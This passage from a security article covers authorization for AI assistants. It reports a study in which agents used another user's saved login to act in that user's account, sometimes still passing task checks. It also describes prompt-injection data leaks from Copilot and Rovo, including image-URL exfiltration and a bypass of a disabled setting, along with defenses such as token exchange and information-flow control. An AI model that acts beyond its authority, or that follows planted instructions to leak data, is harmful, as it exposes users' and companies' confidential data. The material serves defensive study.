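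GCVE, a public database of software vulnerabilities, files this flaw under "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". That category fits the result, but the advisory describes an authentication failure. If a stranger could pose as Alder's HR director, a permission check would use the director's permissions and let the stranger open the pay file.

In the simplest form of this failure, an ordinary employee makes an ordinary request and a service account grants too much access. Neither case fits this. Asana's MCP flaw may have been closer, but Asana hasn't said whether a tool's credential caused it. A vendor that finds such a bug in its own testing has little reason to publish it, so the public record may understate how common these bugs are.

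### A colleague's login in the assistant's memory

An assistant can also exceed a user's permissions by using someone else's login saved in its memory. Suppose Ana's colleague Omar may refund up to $1,000 through a payment company's website. He once gave the assistant his login, and the assistant saved it in a memory that all of Alder's staff share. When Ana asks for a $600 refund, the assistant uses Omar's login. The payment company receives a valid login and a refund request within Omar's limit, so it has no reason to refuse.

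So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, studied this mistake in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 invented users. They treat it as a confused deputy that needs no attacker. Their method separates three events. Exposure means that another user's login reaches the prompt. Misuse means that the agent acts with it, and change means that the other user's account is different afterwards. In AppWorld each event requires the one before it, so the probabilities multiply:

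Pr(change) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(misuse | exposure) × Pr(change | misuse)

The vertical bar means "given". An evaluation that measures only exposure in effect assumes that the middle term is 1.

The researchers put 763 past logins from all the users into one store and retrieved the five most relevant notes for each task. For 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required, those five notes included another user's login. Across 54 ways of writing and searching the notes, this figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. Only dividing the store by user reduced the figure to zero.

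Yet the agents seldom used the logins they retrieved. DeepSeek Flash acted in another user's account in three of 60 runs when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user, and in none of 60 when the notes described earlier tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 did not do so in any of 30 runs.

So and colleagues then built a harder test by giving the agent a memory of the user's logins for several apps and replacing one with another user's valid login. Seven models attempted the same 35 tasks with the login worded in different ways. A "record" listed the username and password under a heading labeling them as saved from the user's own sessions, while a "narrative note" described an earlier session in a sentence. The table gives the number of runs, out of 35, in which the agent acted in the wrong person's account.

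| Model | Record, no owner | Record, owner in a tag at the end | Narrative note, no owner | Narrative note, owner named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 31 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 28 | 18 | 0 |

With an unlabeled record, every model used the wrong login in at least 80% of runs, and the other user's account changed in 4 to 15 of each model's 35 runs. For DeepSeek Flash, the formula gives 1 × 31/35 × 10/31, or about 29%. This figure understates the harm because the audit counted only changes, and most misuse in the simulated Gmail consisted of reading the other person's mail.

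These rates come from a test set up to induce the mistake, and the researchers don't offer them as an estimate of how often assistants make it in practice. The heading strongly implied that the login was the user's, so the agent was arguably just following instructions when it used it. When the memory also contained the user's own login for the app, misuse fell from 31 runs to one for DeepSeek Flash and from 31 to none for Claude Sonnet 5.

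A careless design could still come close to the trap. In the shared store, every retrieved note belonged to somebody else for 79.5% of the required apps. When the researchers retrieved only the best note and worded it as the user's own record, DeepSeek Flash misused it in 34 to 36 of 60 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19 of 30. The low rates in the first experiment therefore seem to depend on how many notes the agent received and how the software worded them. A developer could change either without thinking about security.

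Naming the owner inside the narrative note made the largest difference, reducing misuse from 92 to 1 of the 305 paired runs. The effect persisted when the usernames were phone numbers, so the agents weren't just matching names to usernames. However, when every login in memory was the user's, agents with notes that named the owner completed three to five fewer tasks per model than agents with no memory.

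But a name in a note is only text that the model may take into account. When the note named the current user as the owner of somebody else's login, DeepSeek Flash used the login in 13 of 35 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 used it in 19. With a record that began with an owner field, DeepSeek Flash used it in 32 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 30. If the assistant had saved Omar's login under Ana's name, the label would have made the mistake look correct.

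Ordinary testing can miss this kind of misuse. In 29 runs, the agent used another person's account and still passed AppWorld's official check for task completion. In one of them, DeepSeek Flash ignored an owner tag, bought the earbuds the user wanted with somebody else's saved card, and passed all nine tests. The agents also rarely checked whose account they had logged in to. In an earlier set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 looked at the account's profile after five of 116 such logins.

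### EchoLeak from the inbox to the outside server

Exploiting EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, required no excess rights or stolen login. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the exploit from Aim's research.

An attacker outside the company can't use its Copilot but can email an employee. The mail system correctly accepts the message, which looks like ordinary business correspondence but contains instructions for Copilot.

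When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot searches her mail and retrieves the attacker's message. She is allowed to read her own mail, so a permission check correctly lets the message through.

Copilot also retrieves internal files and messages, which she is allowed to read too. The prompt then contains both a stranger's instructions and the company's confidential data, and the model can follow those instructions when it handles the data.

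Copilot's answer then includes the web address of an image, with confidential details written into it. The program that displays the answer fetches the image automatically, and the request carries the details to the attacker's server. The employee has to use Copilot, but she doesn't have to open the email or click anything.

Only the outgoing request sent data where it shouldn't have gone, and the employee's reading permissions don't apply to it. The request is a tool call in the broad sense, since the model wrote it and software executed it. But few developers would list "display a picture" among the tools that need authorization, so a vendor could check every call to its search, email and refund tools and still miss this one.

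Reddy and Gujral describe the attack as privilege escalation. The term fits in that an outsider gained the use of an employee's access, although Copilot read only what the employee could have read herself. Reducing her permissions would limit how much an outsider could steal through her, but it would not stop the theft. Preventing it would require keeping the outsider's text away from the confidential data or controlling the outgoing request. Microsoft had safeguards against planted instructions, outside links and images from unapproved sites, but the attack got past all of them.

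Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure.

The fix did not end this type of attack. In December 2026 the same research team, by then part of the security company Cato Networks, disclosed three more leaks in Copilot, which Simonovich (2026) describes in *ReLeak*. Each again started with an email that the victim didn't need to open. According to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, the data left in three different ways:

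- Copilot's answer included an image address, as in EchoLeak.
- Copilot saved a document containing a link, and Microsoft's background processing later followed it.
- Copilot ran code in a sandbox that should have had no network access, and the code contacted an outside server.

Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20, 2026. Microsoft fixed the code sandbox on September 17, the saved documents on November 11 and the images on November 15.

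Saving files and running code each add another way for data to leak, even though neither gives Copilot access to data that the user can't read. A reviewer who checks only what a new feature can read would probably approve both.

Cato says that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. It sells protection for AI systems, so some skepticism is reasonable, but the sequence of flaws supports its claim. Microsoft blocked one route for sending data out in 2025, and by 2026 the same team had found three that worked. The attacks still began with a message from a stranger that Copilot retrieved alongside confidential files.

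### Links that contain a prompt

An attacker can also put instructions in a link instead of a document. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search, which accepted a query as part of a web address and treated that text as instructions from the user. An employee who clicked a link to Microsoft's own site could set off a search of her mailbox, calendar and files, and an automatic image request then sent the result to the attacker. Microsoft had a safeguard for the finished answer, but the image request went out before the safeguard took effect.

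In EchoLeak, a carefully designed system might have detected that the instructions came from an outsider's email. That check would not have worked in SearchLeak, because the employee had logged in, the page was genuine, and the attacker's instructions arrived where her own questions normally do. A rule to distrust retrieved documents would not have applied to them. A record of what the user asked for would also have been wrong, because the software would have recorded the attacker's prompt as hers.

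Varonis notes that the attacker in effect gains the victim's access without logging in. The harm may also extend beyond the company's documents, because emails often contain one-time security codes. An attacker who receives a code before it expires could use it to enter another of the victim's accounts.

The Next Web reports that Microsoft assigned the flaw CVE-2026-42824 on June 4, 2026, and rated it critical. The flaw's numerical scores were more moderate, at 6.5 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. According to ThreatCluster, a security news aggregator, Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in early June.

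In August, Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, another set of Copilot flaws involving malicious links. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the attack also planted lasting entries in Copilot's memory. Microsoft has patched the flaws.

Varonis found a similar weakness in Rovo, Atlassian's assistant, and named it RovoBlast. A link could place a complete prompt in Rovo's chat, and a single click by a logged-in user ran it. Rovo gave no warning and didn't ask for confirmation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*.

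Accounts differ on how the data got out. The Hacker News, citing the Bugcrowd record, describes an image request much like SearchLeak's. Infosecurity Magazine describes Rovo's research agent, which can browse websites on its own over several steps. Varonis may well have tried both. The research agent is harder to defend against because visiting websites is its job, and the record of its activity resembled ordinary research.

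RovoBlast exposed only what the person who clicked could reach. If Ana had clicked such a link, the attacker could have collected customers' letters but not the pay file. A firm can tighten this limit by removing access that people don't need, but the limit can protect less than it seems to when the exposed data includes a credential. In the test on Bugcrowd, the researcher got Rovo to send out a private API key from a page in Confluence, Atlassian's product for shared documents. An API key is a credential that one program uses to access another. Someone who steals a working key can keep using it without the victim, and it may give access to systems that Rovo couldn't reach.

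Atlassian fixed RovoBlast on July 8, 2026, and the researcher confirmed the fix.

### A setting that left one tool running

Another security company, PromptArmor, got data out of Rovo in a different way. In its *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, the user uploads a file with hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organize tickets in Jira, Atlassian's product for tracking work. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence as asked. It then adds the results to a web address the attacker controls and opens the address, which sends the data to the attacker.

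The attack worked even when an administrator had switched off web search for the whole organization. That setting removed the search but left a separate tool for opening web pages. According to PromptArmor, this tool would open any address, including one that Rovo had just composed from confidential text. An administrator could reasonably have assumed that switching off web search stopped Rovo from contacting outside websites.

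Mellafe Zuvic's distinction between offering a tool and authorizing a call helps explain the failure. The setting was a capability gate, which controlled only the tools Rovo was offered, and it left the second tool available. Removing that tool too would have closed this route, but Rovo could no longer have opened any web page. A check on each call could have let Rovo open an address that the user supplied and refused one that contained data from her tickets.

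PromptArmor calls the attack "zero-click" and writes of data leaving "across an Atlassian tenant", but The Hacker News is more careful on both points. The victim still has to give Rovo the poisoned file and make a request, and the attacker gets only what the victim can access, including through connected products. "Across an Atlassian tenant" could suggest that the attack broke Atlassian's permissions, which neither company demonstrated.

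PromptArmor told Atlassian about the problem on May 23, 2026, and followed up twice. When it published its findings on August 5, it said Rovo was still vulnerable. That was four weeks after the RovoBlast fix, but neither company's report establishes whether that fix affected this route. As of August 8, The Hacker News could not confirm that Atlassian had closed the route. PromptArmor is also the only source for the finding about the web-search setting.

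Nobody has reported that criminals used any of these leaks. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft stated that there was no evidence of attacks using EchoLeak. ThreatCluster reports none for SearchLeak, and Cato says it knows of none for the three newer flaws. The Hacker News notes that the disclosures of the two Rovo findings contain no evidence of real attacks. Attacks using the Rovo or Copilot flaws could still have gone unreported, because the victims would have seen little to report. In PromptArmor's test, a user who returned to the chat saw only Rovo's suggestions for her tickets.

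## How can each tool call be authorized?

A tool call should go ahead only if the user has the right to make it, the organization has granted that kind of call to the assistant, and the task requires it:

authority(call) = rights(user) ∩ grant(agent) ∩ needs(task)

The symbol ∩ stands for intersection, so a call must belong to all three sets.

### Checking a refund

Ana asks the assistant to refund $60 for order 1182. Alder lets the assistant make refunds and send receipts for its staff, but not change anyone's pay, even when an HR officer asks. Before any money moves, software outside the model checks four things:

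- The assistant's grant includes the refund tool.
- Order 1182 belongs to Alder.
- The amount is within Ana's $100 limit and matches what she asked for.
- The money will go to the card that paid for the order.

The software blocks the $600 refund that Ana typed by mistake because it exceeds her rights, even though it fits the task. The refund for order 1305, prompted by a customer's letter, is within her rights and the assistant's grant, but the task didn't require it.

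The hardest part to establish is what the task needs. Alder keeps records of Ana's rights and the assistant's grant, but nobody writes down what a request like "deal with this customer" permits. If a model works that out after reading the customer's letter, the letter can influence the result. It is safer to work it out from Ana's request alone, before the assistant opens any document. This still fails when an attacker supplies the request, as in SearchLeak.

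The rule covers what the user chooses to do, but a service may need its own authority for other work, such as writing every refund to an audit log that Ana can't edit. The refund service should use its own authority for the log and Ana's for the refund, a distinction that Hardy's compiler couldn't make.

### A token for one user, one assistant and one service

A delegated token can carry the user's identity and the assistant's to the service that makes the refund. OAuth, the usual standard for giving one program limited access to another, has an extension for this called token exchange (RFC 8693). For Ana's refund it works as follows:

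1. Ana logs in. The assistant receives a token that names her and is valid only for the assistant.
2. When the model proposes a refund, the application sends this token to an authorization server, a program that issues tokens. It adds its own credential and the name of the refund service.
3. The authorization server checks both credentials and decides whether the assistant may act for Ana at that service. If so, it issues a short-lived token that names Ana as the user, the assistant as the party acting for her, and the refund service as the only place where the token is valid.
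4. The refund service checks the token's signature, expiry date and intended recipient. It then checks the order, amount and card against Ana's rights.

RFC 8693 also allows a token that names only Ana. The refund service then can't distinguish the assistant's requests from hers, so it can't apply the assistant's narrower grant.

Even a token that names both contains little information about the task. Its scope, which lists the permitted operations, is often a short label such as "refunds" that covers every refund Ana may make. The request to refund order 1305 would therefore carry a valid token.

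### What MCP requires

The MCP specification, revised in July 2026, requires an assistant that requests a token to name the MCP server it will use the token with. That server must reject any token for which it is not the intended recipient, or "audience" (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026). Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, attributes these stricter rules to past failures involving confused audiences and confused deputies.

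An MCP server often has to call another service. Suppose Alder's refund server sends its payments through a payment company. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the refund server to use a separate token issued by the payment company's authorization server, and forbids it from passing on the token it received from the assistant.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains why. If the payment company accepted the assistant's token, the assistant could call it directly and avoid the refund server's checks, such as a limit on refunds per hour. The payment company might also log the refund under the wrong program. Anyone who stole the token from one service could also use it at the other.

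Developers have made this mistake in working software. *ADR-005*, a design record for an open-source MCP server, identifies two token checkers that broke the rules. It replaces them with one that checks each token's audience and adds token exchange for calls to other services. The developers accepted that the change might break existing installations.

The audience check also depends on the identity provider, the program that issues the tokens. Zuplo, which sells software for managing connections between programs, warns that some identity providers ignore the requested audience and issue a token for themselves or for the wrong service. The MCP server must then refuse legitimate requests, which may tempt a developer to turn off the check.

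Authorization remains optional in MCP, and its authorization rules apply only to servers that communicate over HTTP. A server that runs on the user's own computer and exchanges data directly with the assistant should take its credentials from its environment. Those credentials could include a long-lived key with much broader rights than the task needs.

An assistant can start with few permissions and request more when a server refuses a call. This follows the intersection rule at first, but under the specification, the assistant should request its earlier permissions along with the new one so that it doesn't lose them. The token can accumulate permissions over a long session. If Ana makes a refund in the morning and asks for a summary of a letter in the afternoon, the assistant may still hold the refund permission while it reads the letter. Starting each task with a new, narrow token would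 avoid this.

### Arguments the model should not supply

The refund tool described earlier let the model fill in the card and the email address. A better tool would accept only an order number and an amount. The software would take Ana's identity and firm from the login session, look for the order among Alder's orders, and read the card and email address from the order record. An instruction in a letter couldn't redirect the money because the tool would have no field for a card. If the model supplied a Birch order number, the search would find nothing.

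*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) proposes a general version of this design. The model can only request actions from a fixed list, with parameters of specified types. A program that contains no language model then allows or denies each request based on the action, its parameters, the user's identity and the session. Trusted code executes the allowed actions.

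Bhattarai and Vu prove that no output from the model can cause a denied action if the checker works correctly and every call passes through it. The proof follows almost directly from those conditions. Meeting them is the hard part, because it requires writing the right policy and leaving no way around the checker. For example, the checker must run on a server, where a user can't tamper with it.

Identifiers for unfinished work need the same care. An MCP server may create a number for an unfinished refund, which the model passes as an ordinary argument in the next call. Under the Model Context Protocol, servers must not treat knowledge of that number as proof of identity. They should store it with the user ID from the verified token, so that Ana can't continue a colleague's refund by guessing its number.

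Some assistants let the model write entire database queries, which have no short list of arguments to check. The model might write a query for all orders above $500 without limiting it to Alder. The database should enforce row-level security on every query the model writes, so that this one returns only Alder's orders.

The rules protect Birch only if the model's queries run under an account subject to them, unlike the one in the Supabase demonstration. In PostgreSQL, a table's owner bypasses its row-level rules by default. A rule can also fail if it takes the firm's name from a connection setting that a query can change, because a model that may write any query could then switch to another firm's data. Giving each firm its own database account avoids this problem.

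### Separate accounts for agents

An assistant sometimes works with no user present, for instance when it sorts new support tickets overnight. Rovo's automation feature runs such work with the permissions of the employee who set it up. Zimmerman (2026), in *Discussing governance for Rovo agents within Automation flows*, describes a rule that uses its creator's broad access to search for similar tickets and posts the results as a comment. Colleagues who could not have found those tickets themselves can then read about them.

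In reply, Atlassian employee Wallace Chen recommended giving the agent its own account, a feature Atlassian had announced that month. Administrators give the account access only to the projects the agent needs, so the rule no longer depends on its creator's permissions. Another participant objected that large companies would have to maintain permissions for hundreds of agents as well as their staff.

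A separate account may not prevent the leak either. If the agent is allowed to read a restricted project and posts its findings as a comment in an open one, the comment reveals restricted material. The participant suggested showing each reader only the parts they were allowed to see. Chen replied that a comment is the same text for everyone, and that hiding parts of it would require tracking the source of every sentence.

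When a person makes a request and the assistant uses an agent account without checking that person's rights, those rights no longer limit the call. If the account can refund $1,000, Ana can in effect refund $1,000 too, even if her own limit is lower. Agent accounts are therefore better suited to unattended work, and the assistant should use a delegated token when it acts on a person's request.

### Human approval

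An assistant can also ask the user before it makes a consequential call. If a letter leads the model to propose a refund for order 1305, the assistant can show Ana the order, amount and card so that she has a chance to refuse. Her approval shows that she wants the refund, but it can't raise her limit. For a $600 refund, the software would need approval from someone with a higher limit, such as her colleague Omar.

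According to *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), research suggests that approval is MCP's main defense against harmful actions by agents, and often its only one.

People soon stop paying close attention, though. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert et al., 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that users of its coding assistant, Claude Code, approve about 93% of permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. The 93% alone isn't evidence of carelessness, since most of the proposed actions were probably harmless.

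### A permitted read and a harmful send

Valid tokens don't stop the earlier attack, in which a letter gets other customers' orders copied into the note on a receipt. Ana is allowed to read those orders and to send receipts, so the tokens permit both actions. Taking the email address from the order record doesn't help either if the receipt is meant for the customer who wrote the letter.

Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that a user with permission to send email can still send harmful content. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares access control to a gate because it only determines whether an agent may access a resource. Access control doesn't track where the data goes afterward, and this gap led to EchoLeak and the Rovo leaks.

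Alder could remove the note from the receipt tool. But an assistant that drafts letters has to write free text, which could contain another customer's order.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, passes them on to anything derived from it, and checks them before each call. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use one label for whether data comes from a trusted source and another for who may read it. When the software combines data, it also combines the labels:

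trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

{Ana, Omar} ⊔ {Omar, HR officer} = {Omar}

The symbol ⊔ means "combined with". The result is trusted only if all its sources are, and only people who may read every source may read it. The second line uses the same intersection that protects readers in a shared channel.

Nobody can reliably tell which words in a prompt influenced a model's output, so the basic method gives the output the combined label of everything in the prompt.

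Before a call, ordinary code applies one or both of these policies:

- A consequential action, such as a refund, may go ahead only if the model chose it on the basis of trusted data.
- Data may go only to recipients who are allowed to read it.

The first policy stops the refund for order 1305 because the customer's untrusted letter was in the prompt when the model proposed the refund. The second stops the receipt because only Alder's staff may read the other customers' orders.

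Like the audience rule for shared channels, the second policy would stop Ana from giving a customer a delivery date if the software applied it strictly. Developers can relax it by allowing a message that satisfies either policy. Ana can then send the delivery date if no outside text influenced the decision. But if she is answering the customer's letter, the letter is in the prompt, so the software has to block the message or ask for her approval.

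The labels also have to be correct. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proposes deriving reader labels from existing access-control lists. This saves work but copies any errors in those lists, including overly broad access. The paper also states that FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, leaves enforcement to the language model, but Costa and colleagues describe code that checks the policy before each call.

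### CaMeL and FIDES

If one model reads everything, a single untrusted document, such as a letter, makes the rest of the conversation untrusted. CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, avoid this by dividing the work between two models, an idea Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans the tool calls, and a second, "quarantined" model processes untrusted text but can't call tools.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes how CaMeL's planning model turns the user's request into a program before it can see any results. When the program runs, the quarantined model can extract an order number from a letter, but it can't change the program. CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may receive it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formalizes this record as a set of sources and a set of readers.

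A list of sources allows more precise rules than a "trusted" or "untrusted" label. For example, Alder could require that a card number come from its own order records. But somebody has to write a policy for each tool, and Girrens and Wang point out that the protection depends on those policies being correct and complete.

FIDES plans one step at a time. When a tool returns data that is less trusted than the conversation, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can have the quarantined model summarize a letter, then send the summary to Omar without reading the letter or the summary. It can also read the variable, but doing so makes the conversation untrusted and restricts later tool calls.

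Sometimes the planning model needs only one fact from a letter, such as whether the sender wants a refund. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, so the answer can't contain an instruction. A policy may then let the planning model use the answer. A letter could still cause a wrong answer, but it couldn't add an action.

Researchers tested both systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. With GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary assistant. FIDES reduced the number to 21 without policy checks and to zero with them.

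*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks in the Slack tasks even without its policy checks. Setting the program in advance therefore seems to have been enough to stop these attacks.

A fixed program can still use a harmful value. Girrens and Wang give the example of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. When the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice, the program reads it correctly and sends the payment to that account. The attack needs no hidden instruction. To catch it, the software has to check where the account number came from.

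### Tasks these systems can't complete

The policy checks also stop legitimate work. The table gives the percentage of tasks that Costa and colleagues' assistants completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

| Assistant | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

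FIDES recovered much of what the ordinary assistant lost in three of the four groups, but it completed only about half of the banking and Slack tasks. Many banking tasks require the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so the software blocks the payment. An attacker's file could contain the same kind of instruction as a legitimate one, and the labels don't distinguish them.

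CaMeL has a related limitation. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that its plan can't depend on what the tools return. It would therefore struggle with a request to do everything on a to-do list, because the planning model has to write the program before it knows what is on the list. According to Kolluri and colleagues, such defenses reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

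Some failures in the table came from GPT-4o rather than the security policy, because the model sometimes confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Better models should reduce these mistakes, but a stranger's file would still be untrusted.

The checks can also allow a bad decision. In one banking task, the assistant was supposed to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading the untrusted description. The policy permitted the change because the amount was trusted data.

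FIDES doesn't stop information from leaking through the choice of actions. Suppose the assistant sends a supplier a public price list only if a confidential contract is about to end. The price list contains no secrets, but a supplier who knows the rule and receives the list learns that the contract is about to end. Costa and colleagues exclude such leaks from their guarantee because preventing them would rule out too many useful calls. The guarantee also excludes leaks through timing.

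### Memory and approvals in later systems

Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, extends labels to an assistant that remembers earlier requests. The planning model writes a complete plan for each request, and the software checks the labels throughout the plan before any tool runs. SPA stores the results with their labels, so an untrusted account number from Monday's invoice is still labeled untrusted when the user asks to pay the invoice on Tuesday. The planning model sees only a description of the stored invoice.

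In a test of SPA on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, four of 949 attacks succeeded without label checks. With the checks, none did, but task completion fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks rejected about 53% of runs, usually because a plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data.

That is a poor tradeoff on this benchmark, but the attacks planted instructions for extra tool calls, which a fixed plan mostly prevents even without the labels. A test with more false account numbers would better measure what the labels add. Girrens and Wang suggest labeling individual fields and setting separate requirements for each argument, which might let more legitimate plans through.

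Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons of this kind make label checks look worse than they are, because the comparisons usually set a protected assistant that may not ask for approval against an unprotected one that needs none. In practice, a company might require an ordinary assistant to ask before every consequential call. In tests with o3-mini under that rule, the ordinary assistant completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone, FIDES completed 50.1%, and Kolluri and colleagues' own system, Prudentia, completed 59.1%.

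Prudentia gives the planning model the labels and policies so that it can avoid calls that would need approval. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which marks it as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 approvals for the tasks it completed across the benchmark, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed 73.2% of tasks, compared with 75.7% for FIDES.

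One endorsement can have larger consequences than one approval, because if the email also contains a planted instruction that the user overlooks, the software will treat that instruction as trusted too. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people review such requests correctly, so their figures don't measure this risk.

Kim and colleagues' Flowsh applies labels to the command line, where one command can open many files and contact several servers. Because a command's effects are hard to predict, Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox and records the files and servers it reads from. If the labels don't permit a change to a file, Flowsh holds the change back until the user approves it. It blocks forbidden network requests before any data is sent, because nobody can recall data once a server has received it.

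Kim and colleagues ran 17 office tasks three times each with GPT-6.2 Sol. Flowsh completed 88.2% of the runs, with 1.2 approvals per completed task. An assistant that asked for approval before every call it couldn't guarantee was safe completed 96.1%, with 6.7 approvals. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, Flowsh needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 9.7 percentage points lower.

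They also attacked the office tasks, assuming that the attacker controlled everything the model wrote after it read a planted instruction, so the results don't depend on how well the model resists such instructions. With no approvals available, all 40 attacks on Flowsh failed, while all 51 on the unrestricted assistant succeeded. Commands took 412–982 milliseconds each with Flowsh, compared with 61–78 without it.

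Without approvals, Flowsh completed 58.8% of the office runs. It completed all 24 runs in which the data was entirely trusted or entirely public, but only six of the other 27, which combined untrusted and confidential data. With a person available to approve calls, it completed 21 of those 27.

Most of Ana's work combines customers' letters, which are untrusted, with Alder's orders, which are confidential. An assistant that enforces these policies must therefore ask her about many of the letters she answers. Alder can make those requests easier to judge. For a refund, the quarantined model could extract the order number, and the software could look up the order and show Ana the amount and the card. For a reply, the software could show her the recipient and any internal records used in the draft.

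## Can the model itself enforce permissions?

The permission checks described so far run in ordinary software outside the model. Several research groups want the model to do some of the checking itself, so that if Ana asked about something she isn't allowed to know, the model would detect this and decline to answer.

### What a document filter misses

A search filter either lets a chunk into the prompt or keeps it out. Suppose a chunk of an Alder report says that a delivery was late because the driver fell ill, and describes the illness. Ana needs the report to answer a customer, but only HR is allowed to know about the driver's health. If the filter withholds the chunk, she has no explanation for the delay, but including it puts medical details in the prompt. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PERMIT* that such access control governs whether information reaches the model but not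 how the model uses it.

A model can also combine facts that the user is allowed to read and reveal one that she is not allowed to know, as when the assistant worked out a salary from the wage bill of a one-person department. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, studied this in 119 scenarios where several assistants each held a table that was harmless on its own. In one example, the tables linked customer numbers to names, purchases and insurance claims. An attacker who combined them could infer that a man named John was monitoring himself for an undiagnosed heart problem. A filter that judges one table at a time would have allowed every answer.

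The attacker, a Qwen3-32B model, received the right plan of questioning in advance, so the test mainly measured the defenses. When the assistants only reasoned step by step before answering, those running on Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 31–39% of the sensitive questions. When they also had to estimate what the questioner knew and wanted, refusals rose to 89–97%, but success on harmless tasks fell from 65–76% to 52.9–61.6%. Sharing a record of all the questions and letting any assistant veto an answer was a better compromise, which blocked 86–90% of the sensitive questions and preserved 66.3–70.2% of the harmless tasks.

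Knowledge from training doesn't pass through a retrieval filter either. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) held ten-turn conversations with three older open models whose training data included the Enron emails. The models could search only Wikipedia articles that contained none of the contact details the researchers wanted, yet they disclosed real ones. Retrieval reduced these disclosures by 74–83% when the software cleared the conversation after every turn, but by only 26–38% when it kept the full history.

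Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem in *ARBITER* when they tested role permissions on spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons. In one case the model used what it had learned in training to describe a spell that the user's role didn't cover. About 7% of the 389 test questions failed either because of such answers or because the search missed the relevant document. The spells are public, but a model trained on a company's payroll records could reveal salaries in the same way.

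### Instructions, a second model or more training

Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, compared three ways to make models respect permissions when they write database queries. They defined four roles for each of 233 databases from two public collections, Spider and BIRD. The roles ranged from an administrator who could read everything to a role with access to a few harmless tables. For about 55,000 combinations of question and role, the model had to write a query if the role allowed it and refuse otherwise.

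In the simplest design, one model received the permissions and the question together and made the decision. In another, one model wrote the query and a second, the verifier, checked it against the permissions. The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) two small models on examples of correct queries and refusals from Spider.

The table converts some of the published scores into two kinds of mistake. GPT-4o-mini had no worked examples in its prompt.

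| Method | Spider: forbidden requests allowed | Spider: refusals that were wrong | BIRD: forbidden requests allowed | BIRD: refusals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini | 29.2% | 8.8% | 23.8% | 35.1% |
| Separate verifier, GPT-4o-mini | 13.8% | 10.7% | 5.3% | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 7.1% | 6.4% | 19.3% | 43.8% |

Fine-tuning worked best on Spider but carried over poorly to BIRD. The verifier held up better, but when GPT-4o-mini had a few worked examples in its prompt, adding the verifier lowered its F1 score, which combines both kinds of mistake, on both collections.

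Long permission lists caused many more wrong refusals. On BIRD, the share of the verifier's refusals that were correct fell from 86.3% with lists of about 2,700 characters to 53.4% with lists of about 22,700 characters. The verifier still caught 97.4% of forbidden requests with the longer lists, but the paper also gives a leakage rate of 33.0% for those lists, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. Mistral-7B sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the forbidden query anyway.

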